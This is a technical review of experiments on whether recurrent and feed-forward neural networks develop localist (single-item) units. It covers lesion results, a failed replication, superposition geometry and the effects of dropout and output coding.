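| 18 | *k* | .73 | 33% | 0 |
| 56 | *x* | .86 | 0% | 0 |

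Unit 155, the most selective unit in the network, was dispensable, while a much less selective unit for the same letter was essential. Lesions of the 14 units with a B-sel of at least .5 caused failures on an average of 16% of the relevant words, compared with 33% for the 15 ON units below that threshold. Eight ON units could be silenced without any effect on words with their letter.

Losing one localist unit may do little harm because the network has several for a letter. Bowers and colleagues point out that supporters of localist codes in the brain expect this redundancy and would not predict that losing one neuron erases a word. Redundancy may explain why unit 155 was dispensable, since unit 152 also responded to *i*, but it does not explain the result for unit 56, the only selective unit for *x*. Lesioning the 13 ON units that had no other selective unit for their letter caused failures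 on an average of 31% of the relevant words, compared with 21% for the 16 that did have one. This difference is consistent with redundancy, but the network still recalled most of the relevant words even when no second unit was above the threshold.

The other interpretation is that each letter has a distributed code and the localist units are its most selective members. The researchers partly accept this, since they think the network probably has a distributed code for *x* as well as the localist unit. The number of active units is also consistent with this interpretation. After list training with 300 words, a single word activated 14% of the hidden units above .5, or about 28 units. Each letter occurs in a tenth of the words, so a typical word contains the letters for only about three of the 29 ON units. Most of the activity must therefore come from other units, including some of the four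 OFF units.

In the list-trained network with 30 words, 20% of the units were active, so the large vocabulary changed sparsity much less than selectivity. A code in which some units respond to one letter and many others respond to several is hard to classify, which illustrates Plaut and McClelland's 2010 complaint that Bowers took too narrow a view of what distributed representations can look like.

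The OFF units behaved differently. Bowers and colleagues suggested that an OFF unit for *o* is an "anything-but-*o*" unit, so silencing it should cause failures on words without an *o*. Silencing the *o* unit caused failures on all of these words, and silencing an OFF unit for *v* caused failures on 97% of words without a *v*. The other two OFF units had failure rates of only 4% and 6% on the corresponding words. An OFF unit is more active for about nine-tenths of the words than for the rest, so silencing it can change the input to the output layer for nearly the whole vocabulary. The failures may therefore reflect a general disturbance as well as the loss of information about a letter. Bowers and colleagues no longer counted the four OFF units as localist.

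Two more lesions would help distinguish the interpretations. If the network relies on redundant localist units, silencing all the selective units for a letter together should cause failures on nearly every word with that letter. Silencing the other 167 hidden units one at a time would show whether selective units matter more than the rest, a comparison the researchers do not report. They also tested the lesioned network on single words, where there is no blend to separate, so the results do not show whether the letter units help with lists, the purpose the researchers propose for them.

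### Lists, vocabulary or practice?

The four conditions differed in the amount of training as well as in list length and vocabulary. A list contained five words on average, so 15 million lists amount to 75 million words. The table shows how many words and letters were presented in each condition, based on the extended training for the single-word networks.

| Training | Vocabulary | Words presented | Presentations per word | Presentations per letter |
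|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 1 million | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| Single words | 300 | 1 million | 3,300 | 100,000 |
| Lists | 30 | 15 million | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| Lists | 300 | 75 million | 250,000 | 7.5 million |

Localist letter units emerged only in the list-trained condition with the large vocabulary, which also gave the most practice on each letter. Networks in this condition processed each letter five times as often as list-trained networks with the small vocabulary, and 75 times as often as single-word networks. An apparent effect of either list training or vocabulary size could therefore be due to longer training.

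Bowers and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by training networks on single words from the large vocabulary. They made the task harder by reducing the number of hidden units, which lengthened training.

| Hidden units | Trials to reach 100% on familiar words | Recall of new words | Localist units at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 50 | 200,000 | 96.7% | 0 |
| 25 | 700,000 | 88.3% | 0 |
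| 10 | 10 million | 83.9% | 0 |

They concluded that difficulty and long training do not produce localist units by themselves. But only the smallest network trained for a number of trials comparable to the list-trained ones, and it had just ten hidden units. A unit that responds only to *k* is inactive for 90% of words, and a network with ten units to represent 30 letters can hardly leave one inactive that often. The larger networks trained for at most 700,000 trials. A better control would train the original 200-unit network on single words for 75 million trials. Training the list network with 30 words for 15 million trials would also help to separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of practice.

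Another difficulty is that list training with 30 words produced many localist word units in the 2014 experiment, whereas the same vocabulary produced no selective letter units here and no visible pattern in the plots. Lexical bias does not explain the difference, because the 2014 networks could only answer with familiar words. A bias towards those words did no harm, so by the later account the networks should have had little need for localist units.

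The output code is one likely reason for the difference. In 2014, a hidden unit for *gus* could drive the output unit for *gus* directly. In the later experiment, it would have had to drive three letter units, which were also used for other words. That makes word units less useful, but it does not explain why letter units did not develop instead.

The later networks also differed in having to report words one at a time and in order, training on a mixture of list lengths, and using a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) of .0005 instead of .01. The recordings covered all 1,000 words instead of just the 30 in the vocabulary. A hidden unit that responds to *gus* and to the new word *gux* would look localist among the 30 familiar words but not among all 1,000.

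## The attempt to reproduce the word-list result

The evidence for localist units in word-list networks comes from one group of researchers. According to *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, the number of localist codes "scales with the level of the superposition", meaning the number of words a network holds at once. Nicholas Martin tried to reproduce this result for the 2021 thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. Most of Martin's networks recalled lists at least as well as the originals, but none of them developed a localist unit at the original threshold of .5. Longer lists did not reliably produce more selective units.

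### Recording at every position

Martin had two main objections to the original analysis. First, Bowers and colleagues recorded responses only to single words, so a unit that seemed to represent *n* might respond to another letter later in a list. Second, the networks trained on lists of seven words drawn from a set of 300 made so many errors that their hidden activity may not reflect a working solution.

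Martin tested each network on lists of the length it had learned and recorded every hidden unit's activation after each word. Each word appeared once in each position, with different neighbours each time. Martin excluded networks that recalled fewer than a tenth of the lists perfectly, and left out items that the remaining networks got wrong.

Martin also counted units at lower thresholds, calling them selective rather than localist. A unit was selective for a word if its B-sel was at least .1, and selective for a letter if its B-sel was above 0. The threshold for words is higher because every unit has a B-sel above 0 for the word that activates it most. To have a B-sel above 0 for a letter, a unit has to separate every word with the letter from every word without it.

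The task, the number of hidden units and the output code followed the 2014 design. Martin used only the input code with three units per letter, which had produced the most localist units, so these experiments do not test the effect of input overlap.

### Three sets of trained networks

The 2014 paper did not discuss the initial weights or the optimiser, the rule for turning calculated errors into weight changes. Martin first searched for settings that gave good recall of seven words from the large vocabulary. The resulting networks had small initial weights, with a standard deviation of about .18, and changed their weights after every 32 lists.

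Ivan Vankov, who had run the original simulations, told Martin that the result might depend on these settings. In the original simulations, the weights started at random values between −1 and 1 and changed after every list. Martin trained another set of networks in this way.

Another set had small initial weights but used long short-term memory (LSTM) units. An LSTM unit has a memory cell and learned gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. This helps it keep information longer than a simple recurrent unit can.

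Martin trained five networks of each type for each vocabulary and list length, 120 in total. The table shows the share of lists from the 300-word vocabulary that the networks recalled without a mistake.

| Words per list | 2014 networks | Small initial weights | Large initial weights | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 78% | 87% | 99% |
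| 7 | about 20% | 29% | 36% | 98% |

With 30 words, all the networks had perfect accuracy except the LSTMs trained on lists of seven. These averaged 91% because training stopped too early for two of the five. The LSTM results for 300 words counter the objection about accuracy, since these networks could do the task even in the hardest condition.

The highest B-sel was .26 in the networks with small initial weights, .47 in those with large initial weights and .10 in the LSTMs. All three scores were for words in the small vocabulary. The next table gives the average number of selective units out of 200, recorded at the first word of the list.

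| Networks | Vocabulary | Word units, lists of one | Word units, lists of seven | Letter units, lists of one | Letter units, lists of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small initial weights | 30 | 14 | 18 | 27 | 25 |
| Large initial weights | 30 | 39 | 39 | 27 | 29 |
| LSTM | 30 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 26 |
| Small initial weights | 300 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Large initial weights | 300 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

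List length had no statistically significant effect in any of the three sets. Networks that learned single words, and so never had to keep several words apart, had about as many selective units as networks that learned lists. Vocabulary size had a large effect, but for letters it was the opposite of the 2014 result. The original networks developed localist letter units with 300 words, whereas Martin's had selective letter units almost only with 30.

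One result hints at an effect of list length. In networks with large initial weights and a 300-word vocabulary, the average number of selective word units was 1.4, 2.2, 1.2 and 5.6 for lists of one, three, five and seven words. Martin's statistical tests appear to combine the two vocabularies, and the much larger difference between vocabularies could hide an effect of this size. However, accuracy was also lowest for lists of seven, so leaving out wrong answers may have left fewer words to compare, which makes a gap of .1 more likely by chance.

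Recording at later positions gave similar numbers of selective units, but many of them were now selective for something else. In networks with small initial weights trained on three-word lists drawn from a vocabulary of 30, an average of 17 units were selective for a word at the first position, and only seven remained selective for the same word at all three positions.

The test would miss dedicated memory units, so this change does not show that the networks lacked them. Suppose a unit switches on for *ban* and stays on until the end of the list. Three of Martin's test lists contain *ban*: *ban, bop, cis*; *moor, ban, baaq*; and *mow, maat, ban*. The unit is on after the third word of all three, so it appears to respond to *cis* and *baaq* as strongly as to *ban*, and its B-sel for *ban* would be zero.

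A better test would record the hidden layer at the end of each list and compare lists with and without *ban*. Neither Martin nor Bowers and colleagues report doing this. The problem does not affect the first-position counts, which are comparable with the 2014 counts and still contradict them.

### Why initial weights matter

Martin also measured selectivity in 72 networks of simple recurrent units before training, to find out how much of it came from the initial weights. The weights came from the two schemes above or from the default scheme in Martin's software, which Martin had used for the LSTMs. Martin reports default limits of ±.32 for the small vocabulary, but the formula gives ±.16 for 30 input units and 200 hidden units, which fits the results better.

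The table compares untrained and trained networks for single words from the small vocabulary. The typical activations are calculated for totals one standard deviation below and above zero.

| Initial weights | Typical activations before training | Word units, untrained | Word units, trained | Letter units, untrained | Letter units, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation .18 | .37 to .63 | 13 | 14 | 27 | 27 |
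| Between −1 and 1 | .15 to .85 | 35 | 39 | 29 | 27 |
| Software default | .43 to .57 | 0.3 | 0 (LSTM) | 29 | 23 (LSTM) |

Initial weights affect the word counts because B-sel measures a gap in activation, and larger weights spread out the activations. Each word switches on nine input units. If their weights lie between −1 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.7, and the sigmoid function turns sums of −1.7 and 1.7 into activations of .15 and .85. With the software default, most activations are so close to .5 that a gap of .1 between one word and all the others is rare.

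The letter counts hardly depend on the scheme. A B-sel just above 0 requires the activations to be in the right order, but the gaps between them can be any size. Multiplying all the input weights by the same number changes the gaps but not the order.

Training changed both counts very little. One likely reason is that the hidden layer did not need to change much. The random initial weights almost certainly give the 30 words linearly independent patterns already, so the network can learn the task mostly by adjusting its output weights.

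Initial weights can also influence which solution a network learns. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a simpler task in which a linear network has to reproduce one number after a delay. Many different sets of weights solve this task exactly. Training from small initial weights leads to a solution in which the input, recurrent and output weights line up along one direction. The task involves only one item, so it does not test the superposition catastrophe, but it shows that a network's code cannot be identified from good recall alone.

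The most selective unit in Martin's four experiments was in an untrained network with weights between −1 and 1. Its B-sel for one word was .498, just below the threshold for a localist unit. Such selectivity can therefore arise by chance, without any need to distinguish between words.

Large initial weights do not explain the 2014 result, however. None of the 24 untrained networks with these weights had a unit above .5, while the 2014 networks trained on lists of seven had localist units for an average of 21 of their 30 words. The 2014 networks also had far fewer localist units when they learned single words, a difference that random initial weights cannot explain.

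### How many letter units to expect by chance

Martin had expected almost no letter-selective units before training. In the small vocabulary, each letter occurs in three of the 30 words. If a unit's activations put the words in random order, the probability that the three words with a given letter are either the three most active or the three least active is

2 × (3/30 × 2/29 × 1/28) = .00049

A unit counts as selective if it is selective for any of the 30 letters. The probability for one particular letter is .00049, so the expected number is 30 × .00049, or .015 per unit, which gives about three units in a network of 200. The untrained networks had about 27, nine times as many. Martin concluded that about one unit in 2,000 would be selective for a letter, but that is the probability for one particular letter.

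The remaining difference arises because the order of the words is not random. All three words that begin with *b* switch on the same three input units. If a hidden unit has weights of .8, .7 and .9 from these inputs, they add 2.4 to its total input for each *b* word, whatever the word's other letters are. The three words therefore tend to move up or down the order together.

This helps much less with 300 words. Each letter now occurs in 30 words, and a selective unit must be either more active or less active for all 30 than for any of the other 270. The contribution from *b* has to outweigh the differences among 30 combinations of vowel and final consonant, instead of three. As a result, untrained networks with the 300-word vocabulary had almost no letter-selective units.

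Chance can also explain why Martin found more word-selective units with the small vocabulary. The two highest of 30 random values are usually further apart than the two highest of 300.

The same reasoning makes the original letter units hard to dismiss as accidents. In 2014, they separated 30 words from 270 by a gap of more than .5, which random weights would almost never do. Martin agrees that training must have produced them. Why training produced them in only one of the two sets of networks remains unexplained.

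### How close the replication came

Martin could not reproduce the original training exactly. The 2014 simulations ran in a program called LENS and used an optimiser specific to it, and every hidden unit started each list with an activation of .5. When Martin combined these settings in different software, the networks failed to learn. They also failed with ordinary gradient descent, the closest standard alternative to the original optimiser. Martin therefore used versions of the Adam optimiser and started the simple recurrent units with an activation of 0 for each list.

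The failure to reproduce the result suggests that the two programs differed in some other way that Martin did not identify. Martin therefore treats the results as evidence that the 2014 finding does not hold for recurrent networks in general, but does not claim that it was wrong for the original networks.

The amount of training also differed, because Martin stopped when the error no longer improved instead of after a fixed number of lists.

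| Networks | Vocabulary | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 30 | 1 million |
| Small initial weights | 30 | 160,000 to 390,000 |
| Large initial weights | 30 | 47,000 to 150,000 |
| 2014 | 300 | 20 million |
| Small initial weights | 300 | 210,000 to 1 million |
| Large initial weights | 300 | 610,000 to 2.4 million |

The networks with small initial weights processed more lists than the originals in most conditions, but their weights were updated only once every 32 lists. The size of each update depends on the optimiser, so the numbers of lists and updates do not directly measure learning. Still, localist units may develop slowly after a network has learned to recall the lists, in which case the training of Martin's networks may have stopped too soon. Rerunning the original LENS simulations and changing one setting at a time would help to show which differences matter.

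### Combining items learned separately

All of these networks that had to recall several words at once were also trained on several words at once. Martin's LSTMs were trained on about 23 million seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, out of 40 trillion possible lists. Nearly every test list was therefore a new combination, but each pair of words had appeared together in about 11,000 training lists on average.

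In *Standard feedforward neural networks with backprop cannot support cognitive superposition*, Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani tested networks on combinations of items that the networks had learned only separately. They use "cognitive superposition" to mean the ability to keep any two such items active and distinct. Their networks had no recurrent connections, so they presented the two items together, and the networks did not have to remember either one.

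The poster *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition* describes the design of the same study. The networks had an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer of 20 units each. In one experiment, input unit 1 had to switch on output units 1 to 5, and input unit 20 had to switch on output units 16 to 20. After training, the researchers switched on both inputs, so the correct output was all ten of these units. Other experiments used different numbers of active units.

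The networks did not produce the complete answer in any of the 75 trials. The abstract defines accuracy as the share of the correct output units that came on and reports an average of 38%, while the poster reports 36%. Vanegdom and colleagues attribute the failures to backpropagation, which they say gives every weight a role in every item and so spreads each item across the whole hidden layer.

A simpler explanation would apply to localist units as well. During training, an output unit has to stay off for every item it does not belong to, and negative weights are an easy way to keep it off. Suppose each item has its own hidden unit, which adds 4 to the totals of its own output units and subtracts 6 from all the others. Either item alone produces the right answer. When two items are active together, all ten of their output units receive 4 − 6 = −2 and stay off. The experiment shows that learning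 items one at a time may not prepare a network to combine them, but it does not show that distributed codes are the reason.

Garagnani prefers networks that learn by strengthening connections between units that are active together and weakening connections between units that are not. A six-layer network of this kind learned 12 patterns, and each pattern came to activate its own group of strongly connected units. Any two groups shared less than 5% of their units across a wide range of membership thresholds. In one demonstration, one group stayed active while an input activated another, and the two did not blend. Most units belong to a single group, so the network's code is closer to many selective units per item than to a fully distributed code.

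### Holding several items in shared units

Recurrent networks can also keep items distinct without dedicating a unit to any single item. Suppose a network remembers two numbers, *a* and *b*, by storing *a* + *b* in one hidden unit and *a* − *b* in another. Both units respond to both numbers, but half the sum of their activations is *a* and half the difference is *b*. The two numbers lie along perpendicular directions in activation space, so changing one does not affect the reading of the other.

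Trained networks can learn codes of this kind. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021), networks were shown two lines in sequence and had to report the angle of each. They stored the angles in orthogonal subspaces, sets of directions at right angles to each other. Both lines arrived through the same input units, so the second could have overwritten the first. The connections suggested that the networks moved their memory of the first line to a different subspace while receiving the second.

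In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) studied a similar task in which networks had to reproduce two angles in order after a delay. One remembered angle can be any point on a circle. A second angle adds a circle of possibilities for every point on the first, so the possible states of the hidden layer form the surface of a doughnut. They proved that each further item adds one dimension to this surface. During recall, the network compressed the surface along the directions of the items it did not need yet, which reduced those items' effect on the output.

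Orthogonal subspaces do not rule out dedicated units, because two groups of units with no members in common also form orthogonal subspaces. Evidence from individual units is still needed. In a separate decision task, Pellegrino and Chadwick found that responses to a change in the input formed a bell curve across units, as a distributed code would produce, with many units contributing to different degrees.

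*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) distinguishes two ways a network can organise its subspaces. An object can stay in the same subspace (fixed slots), or it can move to a new subspace whenever another object arrives (subspaces based on age).

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, show how directions based on age can arise. They trained networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. Without the sigmoid function and the constants, the equation for the hidden layer in the 2014 experiment becomes

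*h*ₜ = *Wx*ₜ + *UWx*ₜ₋₁ + *U*²*Wx*ₜ₋₂ + …

At each step, the recurrent weights *U* act again on every earlier input and can change its direction. The direction then indicates both what the input was and how long ago it arrived.

If there are enough hidden units, all the directions can be at right angles to each other. Otherwise some overlap, and two active directions may add up to something close to a third. The network then cannot distinguish the first two inputs from the third input alone. Sharma and colleagues call this composition interference, and it is a geometric description of the superposition catastrophe. In their formula for the error of a linear network, it grows with the square of the probability that an input is active, so it matters little when inputs are rarely active.

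Longer delays use up more of the available space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks with two hidden units and five possible features kept all five features with no delay, three at a delay of one step, two at two steps and one at three steps or more. The networks tended to keep a feature for the whole delay or drop it entirely.

One direction per word is enough for the word-list task, because the network can report the words in any order and so does not need separate directions for different positions. But 300 directions cannot all be at right angles in a layer of 200 units, so this code needs feature superposition.

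To estimate how well such a code could work, suppose each word has a random direction and the hidden layer adds up the directions of the words in the list. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* analyses codes of this type. If each direction has length 1, the match between a word's direction and the total averages 1 for words in the list and 0 for all others. For an absent word, random overlaps give the match a standard deviation of √(*k* ÷ 200), where *k* is the number of words in the list. The network reports every word whose match is above .5.

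| Words per list | Random directions (calculated) | 2014 networks | Martin, small initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| 7 | 33% | about 20% | 29% |

The close match may be a coincidence, since training does not produce random directions and sigmoid units do not simply add their inputs. But it means a fully distributed code could reach the accuracy of the 2014 networks without any localist units. Martin's LSTMs did much better, recalling 98% of seven-word lists, and none of their units met even the lower selectivity thresholds.

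## Dropout, output code and layer size in small feed-forward networks

Localist units may also have causes unrelated to holding several items at once. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) looked for them in feed-forward networks, which carry nothing over from one input to the next. The networks sorted patterns into ten classes, one pattern at a time, so the superposition catastrophe could not occur. Yet all 220 networks trained under the standard conditions developed at least eight localist units, or "local codes" in the paper's terms. However, the threshold for counting a unit as localist was much lower than in the word-list experiments.

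### Inputs with a known shared feature

The researchers generated artificial inputs so that they would know exactly what the members of a class had in common. Each input is a string of 500 bits, divided into ten blocks of 50, with one block for each class. The network has one input unit per bit. Each member of a class has ones throughout that class's block and a fixed number of ones scattered at random over the other 450 bits.

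A 12-bit version with three classes and two random ones per input shows the method. The shared blocks are in bold.

| Input | Bits 1–4 | Bits 5–8 | Bits 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first member | **1111** | 0100 | 0010 |
| Class A, second member | **1111** | 0001 | 1000 |
| Class B | 0010 | **1111** | 0100 |
| Class C | 1000 | 0010 | **1111** |

The two members of class A differ in four bits, while the first of them differs from the member of class B in eight.

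The standard data set has 500 inputs, 50 per class. In each input, 150 randomly chosen bits, a third of those outside its own block, are on. No single bit identifies a class, because a bit that is on for every member of class A is also on for about a third of the inputs from other classes.

A hidden unit can identify the class by adding up the bits in one block. Members of the class have 50 ones there, while the 450 other inputs have about 17 on average and about 26 at most. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of .2 from each bit in the block, no other inputs and a constant of −7.6. Its total is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 for members of the class and at most about 5.2 − 7.6 = −2.4 for non-members. The sigmoid function turns these totals into activations of .92 and .08, so the unit has a B-sel of about .83.

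### What counted as localist

The networks had 500 input units and one hidden layer, whose size varied. The hidden units were sigmoid, except in tests of ReLUs. In the standard output code, each class had its own pattern over 50 output units, with 25 on. Training lasted 45,000 epochs, or passes through the data set, and every network learned to classify all its inputs correctly. Each plotted result was an average over at least ten networks.

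Gale and colleagues counted a unit as localist if a gap of more than .05 separated its activations for one class from its activations for all other inputs. The threshold was .5 in 2014 and .1 in 2015. They report that most of the units they counted were above .05, but the two they plot have gaps of only about .12 and .2, too small to have counted in 2014. A unit that only detected a block could reach .83, so many of these units probably respond to other things as well.

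The gap is the same as in B-sel, but the paper's formula is correct only for ON units. If an OFF unit's activations are .1 to .2 for its class and .5 to .9 for the rest, the gap is .3, while the formula gives −.8, the negative of the unit's whole range.

The paper also calculates that a class of 50 would be extremely unlikely to separate from the other 450 inputs by chance. The calculation assumes that the inputs are in random order, but they are not, because members of a class share 50 active input units. Martin's untrained word-list networks had many letter-selective units for a similar reason.

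Random weights are still an unlikely source of the units here, so training must have created nearly all of them. If a hidden unit's weights are random with a standard deviation of 1, its total input has a standard deviation of about 4.7 between class averages and about 10 within a class. To separate 50 members from 450 other inputs, the class average would have to be more than 50 above the rest.

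It is less clear whether the units would remain selective for new inputs. The researchers chose this task because they could test the network on "all possible patterns", but the method can generate about 10¹²³ different members of each class, which is too many to test. A unit with a gap of .06 over 500 training inputs could easily lose that gap over a few hundred new ones.

### How reliable the shared feature must be

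Networks developed far more localist units when each input contained 50 random 1s instead of 150, and the number of localist units peaked at a larger hidden layer size, 2,000 units. The table gives the average number of bits by which two inputs differ, calculated from how the researchers built the inputs.

| Random ones per input | Two inputs of the same class | Two inputs of different classes |
|---|---|---|
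| 50 | 89 | 168 |
| 100 | 156 | 216 |
| 150 | 200 | 244 |

Gale and colleagues point out that with 50 random ones, any two members of a class are more alike than any two inputs from different classes. With 100 or 150, the ranges of within-class and between-class similarity overlap. Using 50 also means that inputs from other classes have at most about 12 ones in the class's shared block, instead of 26, so a hidden unit can more easily separate the class.

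The researchers then made the shared block less reliable by switching some of its ones to zero, choosing different bits for each input. The number of localist units fell with the square root of the share switched off. For 500 hidden units, the fitted curve is

number of localist units = 20.62 − 30.65 × √*P*

where *P* is the share of the block switched off. For 1,000 hidden units, the two constants are 19.72 and 32.29. The table shows values calculated from these curves.

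| Share of block switched off | Ones left in the block | Localist units, 500 hidden units | Localist units, 1,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 20.6 | 19.7 |
| 10% | 45 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 35 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 30 | 1.2 | 0 |

Losing a tenth of the block halves the number of localist units, and losing about 40% removes almost all of them. The block is still informative at that point, since 60% of its bits are on, compared with a third of the bits elsewhere. Counting the ones would usually separate the class, with 30 for its members and at most about 26 for other inputs. The networks still classified every input correctly, so the task did not require localist units. In these experiments, many units seem to become selective for a class only when it has an almost perfectly reliable feature.

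Here, 50 inputs share both a feature and a correct answer, so a unit that detects the feature helps with all 50. Vankov and Bowers's 2017 networks had to learn arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, which could help explain why overlapping inputs produced no localist units in them.

### Number of examples

Localist units were also more common when there were fewer examples per class. Gale and colleagues suggest that with few examples, it is more efficient for a network to learn the shared block as a shortcut. They add that small classes are more likely to share irrelevant features by accident.

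The counting method may account for part of the effect. A unit counts as localist only if there is a gap between its activations for one class and its activations for all other inputs. A single exception closes that gap, and larger data sets contain more extreme cases. Suppose a unit's activations follow a bell curve of the same width for the class and for all other inputs. With ten examples in each of the ten classes, the class average typically has to be about 4 standard deviations above the rest before a gap opens. With 50 examples per class, it has to be about 5.3 above, and with 100 about 5.7. A unit could therefore be equally good at detecting a class in all three data sets but count as localist only in the smallest. Maximum informedness would be less affected, because one exception among hundreds of inputs barely changes it.

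More training cannot explain the effect. All networks trained for the same number of epochs, so those with fewer examples processed fewer inputs in total.

### Hidden-layer size and training time

In the standard data set, the number of localist units peaked in networks with about 1,000 hidden units, and their share of the layer peaked at about 500 hidden units. The number hardly changed between those two sizes. The fitted curves above start at about 20 localist units for both, which is 4% of the smaller layer and 2% of the larger one. The share was usually between 0 and 10%.

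The researchers think localist units use limited capacity efficiently, and that a very large layer has enough spare capacity to do without them. The decline in localist units in very large layers may also have a simpler cause. When many hidden units contribute to the output, each has to change less during training, so fewer may develop a gap above .05.

ReLUs produced slightly more localist units than sigmoid units, and the number peaked at a smaller layer size. Gale and colleagues attribute this to faster learning, since all training stopped after 45,000 epochs. But ReLUs can also reach a gap of .05 more easily because their activations can exceed 1, and the paper does not mention rescaling them. Such a small difference is weak evidence about which type of unit favours localist codes.

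The paper's remarks about training time seem to conflict. One is that the number of selective units stopped changing once a network reached 100% accuracy, although the gaps continued to widen. Another is that longer training produces more localist units, probably because more units pass the threshold. Both can be true if the first remark refers to units with any gap at all and the second to units with a gap above .05. On this reading, the set of units that separate a class stops changing early, and further training widens the gaps.

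Longer training might therefore have widened some of the gaps in Martin's networks. But the 2018 paper does not report gaps growing from below .1 to above .5, which is what the original word-list result would require.

### The effect of one-hot outputs

The networks described so far had distributed output codes. Gale and colleagues chose these because they worried that one-hot outputs, which are themselves localist, would artificially induce localist units in the hidden layer. But when they tried one-hot outputs, very few localist units emerged.

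This is surprising because, in the word-list experiments, localist word units emerged only in networks with one-hot outputs. The 2018 result suggests that one-hot outputs do not favour localist units in general. It fits better with Martin's networks, which had one-hot outputs and no units above .5.

The researchers' explanation is that a network benefits from having a few localist units somewhere, so they emerge in the hidden layer only if the output layer does not already have them. The two output codes could produce this pattern because they require different computations. With the distributed code, each output unit must turn on for an average of five unrelated classes out of ten. It helps to identify the class first and then switch on the right output pattern, and a localist hidden unit does the first step. With one-hot outputs, identifying the class is the whole task, and each output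 unit can do it by combining many hidden units that are only weakly related to the class.

However, the two codes differ in size and in how many units are on, as well as in whether they are localist. The one-hot code has ten output units instead of 50, and one is on for each input instead of 25. With fewer output units, the hidden layer receives fewer error signals, which could slow the growth of gaps. A code with 50 output units, five reserved for each class, would keep the output layer the same size while giving every output unit a single class to detect.

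Image classifiers normally have one output unit per category, so the researchers predicted that localist units would be very rare in the last hidden layer. They also thought such units were unlikely in the earliest layers, where members of a category share few features, and more likely in the layers in between.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of hidden units at each training step and leaves all units active after training. Programmers use it to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. Gale and colleagues trained more than 200 networks at each of five dropout rates.

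| Dropout | Networks | Fewest localist units | Mean | Most | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 8 | 18.4 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 310 | 4 | 16.1 | 29 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 260 | 7 | 20.7 | 41 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 250 | 15 | 34.5 | 57 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 250 | 0 | 73.8 | 125 | 24.5 |

The number of localist units increases with dropout only at high rates, a limit the abstract leaves out. At 20%, the mean is lower than without dropout, and the difference is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 50%, the mean is only about two units higher than without dropout. Programmers generally use rates between 20% and 50%, so ordinary dropout has little effect in these networks. The large increase comes at 70% and 90%, rates that programmers tend to avoid because they slow training.

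The number of localist units also varied much more between networks at 90% dropout, where one network had none and another had 125. At 0%, 20% and 50%, the distribution of counts seemed to have two overlapping peaks. The researchers take this as a sign that networks can solve the task in more than one way, and that dropout changes how often each solution occurs.

One explanation for the increase in localist units under dropout is that they protect against noise. At 20% dropout, a fully distributed code always loses a fifth of its information, while a single localist unit is unaffected 80% of the time and loses everything the other 20%. On this account, several localist units for the same class would provide further protection.

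The first part of this argument does not show an advantage for localist units. At 20% dropout, both codes lose 20% of their information on average. The distributed code loses a little information at every training step, which a network can often tolerate, while a single localist unit fails completely at one step in five. At 90% dropout it would fail at nine steps in ten, so any protection has to come from duplicates of the unit.

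If a class has *d* localist units and the dropout rate is *p*, dropout turns them all off at once with probability *p*ᵈ. The next table gives this probability for the average counts, assuming that each of the ten classes has the same number of localist units.

| Dropout | Localist units per class | Chance that all are off | Units needed to reduce the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 7% | 3 |
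| 50% | 2.1 | 24% | 7 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 29% | 13 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 46% | 44 |

The number of duplicates grows too slowly to offset the rising dropout rate. At 90% dropout, a class would lose all its localist units at almost half of training steps. This would happen even more often on average if some classes have more units than others. Duplicates help, since a single unit would be dropped 90% of the time, but the network must also get much of its information about the class from other hidden units.

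A distributed code can also be redundant, spreading the same information over more units than it needs. With hundreds of units, the share that dropout leaves active at each step is fairly predictable. Dropout can therefore explain the increase in localist units only if it favours selectivity itself.

Dropout might encourage localist units by making it risky for units to depend on each other. Suppose a network stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, as *a* + *b* in one hidden unit and *a* − *b* in another. It needs both units to recover either number. If each number has its own unit, losing one unit leaves the other number intact.

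| Dropout | Chance of recovering *a* from a dedicated unit | Chance of recovering *a* from the two mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |

The dedicated unit has a small advantage at 20% dropout and a tenfold advantage at 90%, which roughly fits the steep increase in localist units at high dropout rates but does not explain the dip at 20%.

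This argument suggests why units would be useful on their own, but such units need not respond to only one class. A unit that is on for five of the ten classes gives one bit of information about the class, compared with an average of 0.47 bits for a unit that is on for only one. With the distributed output code, a five-class unit could also drive some output units directly. The gap measure compares one class with all the rest, so it would miss these units, which could also have become more common with dropout.

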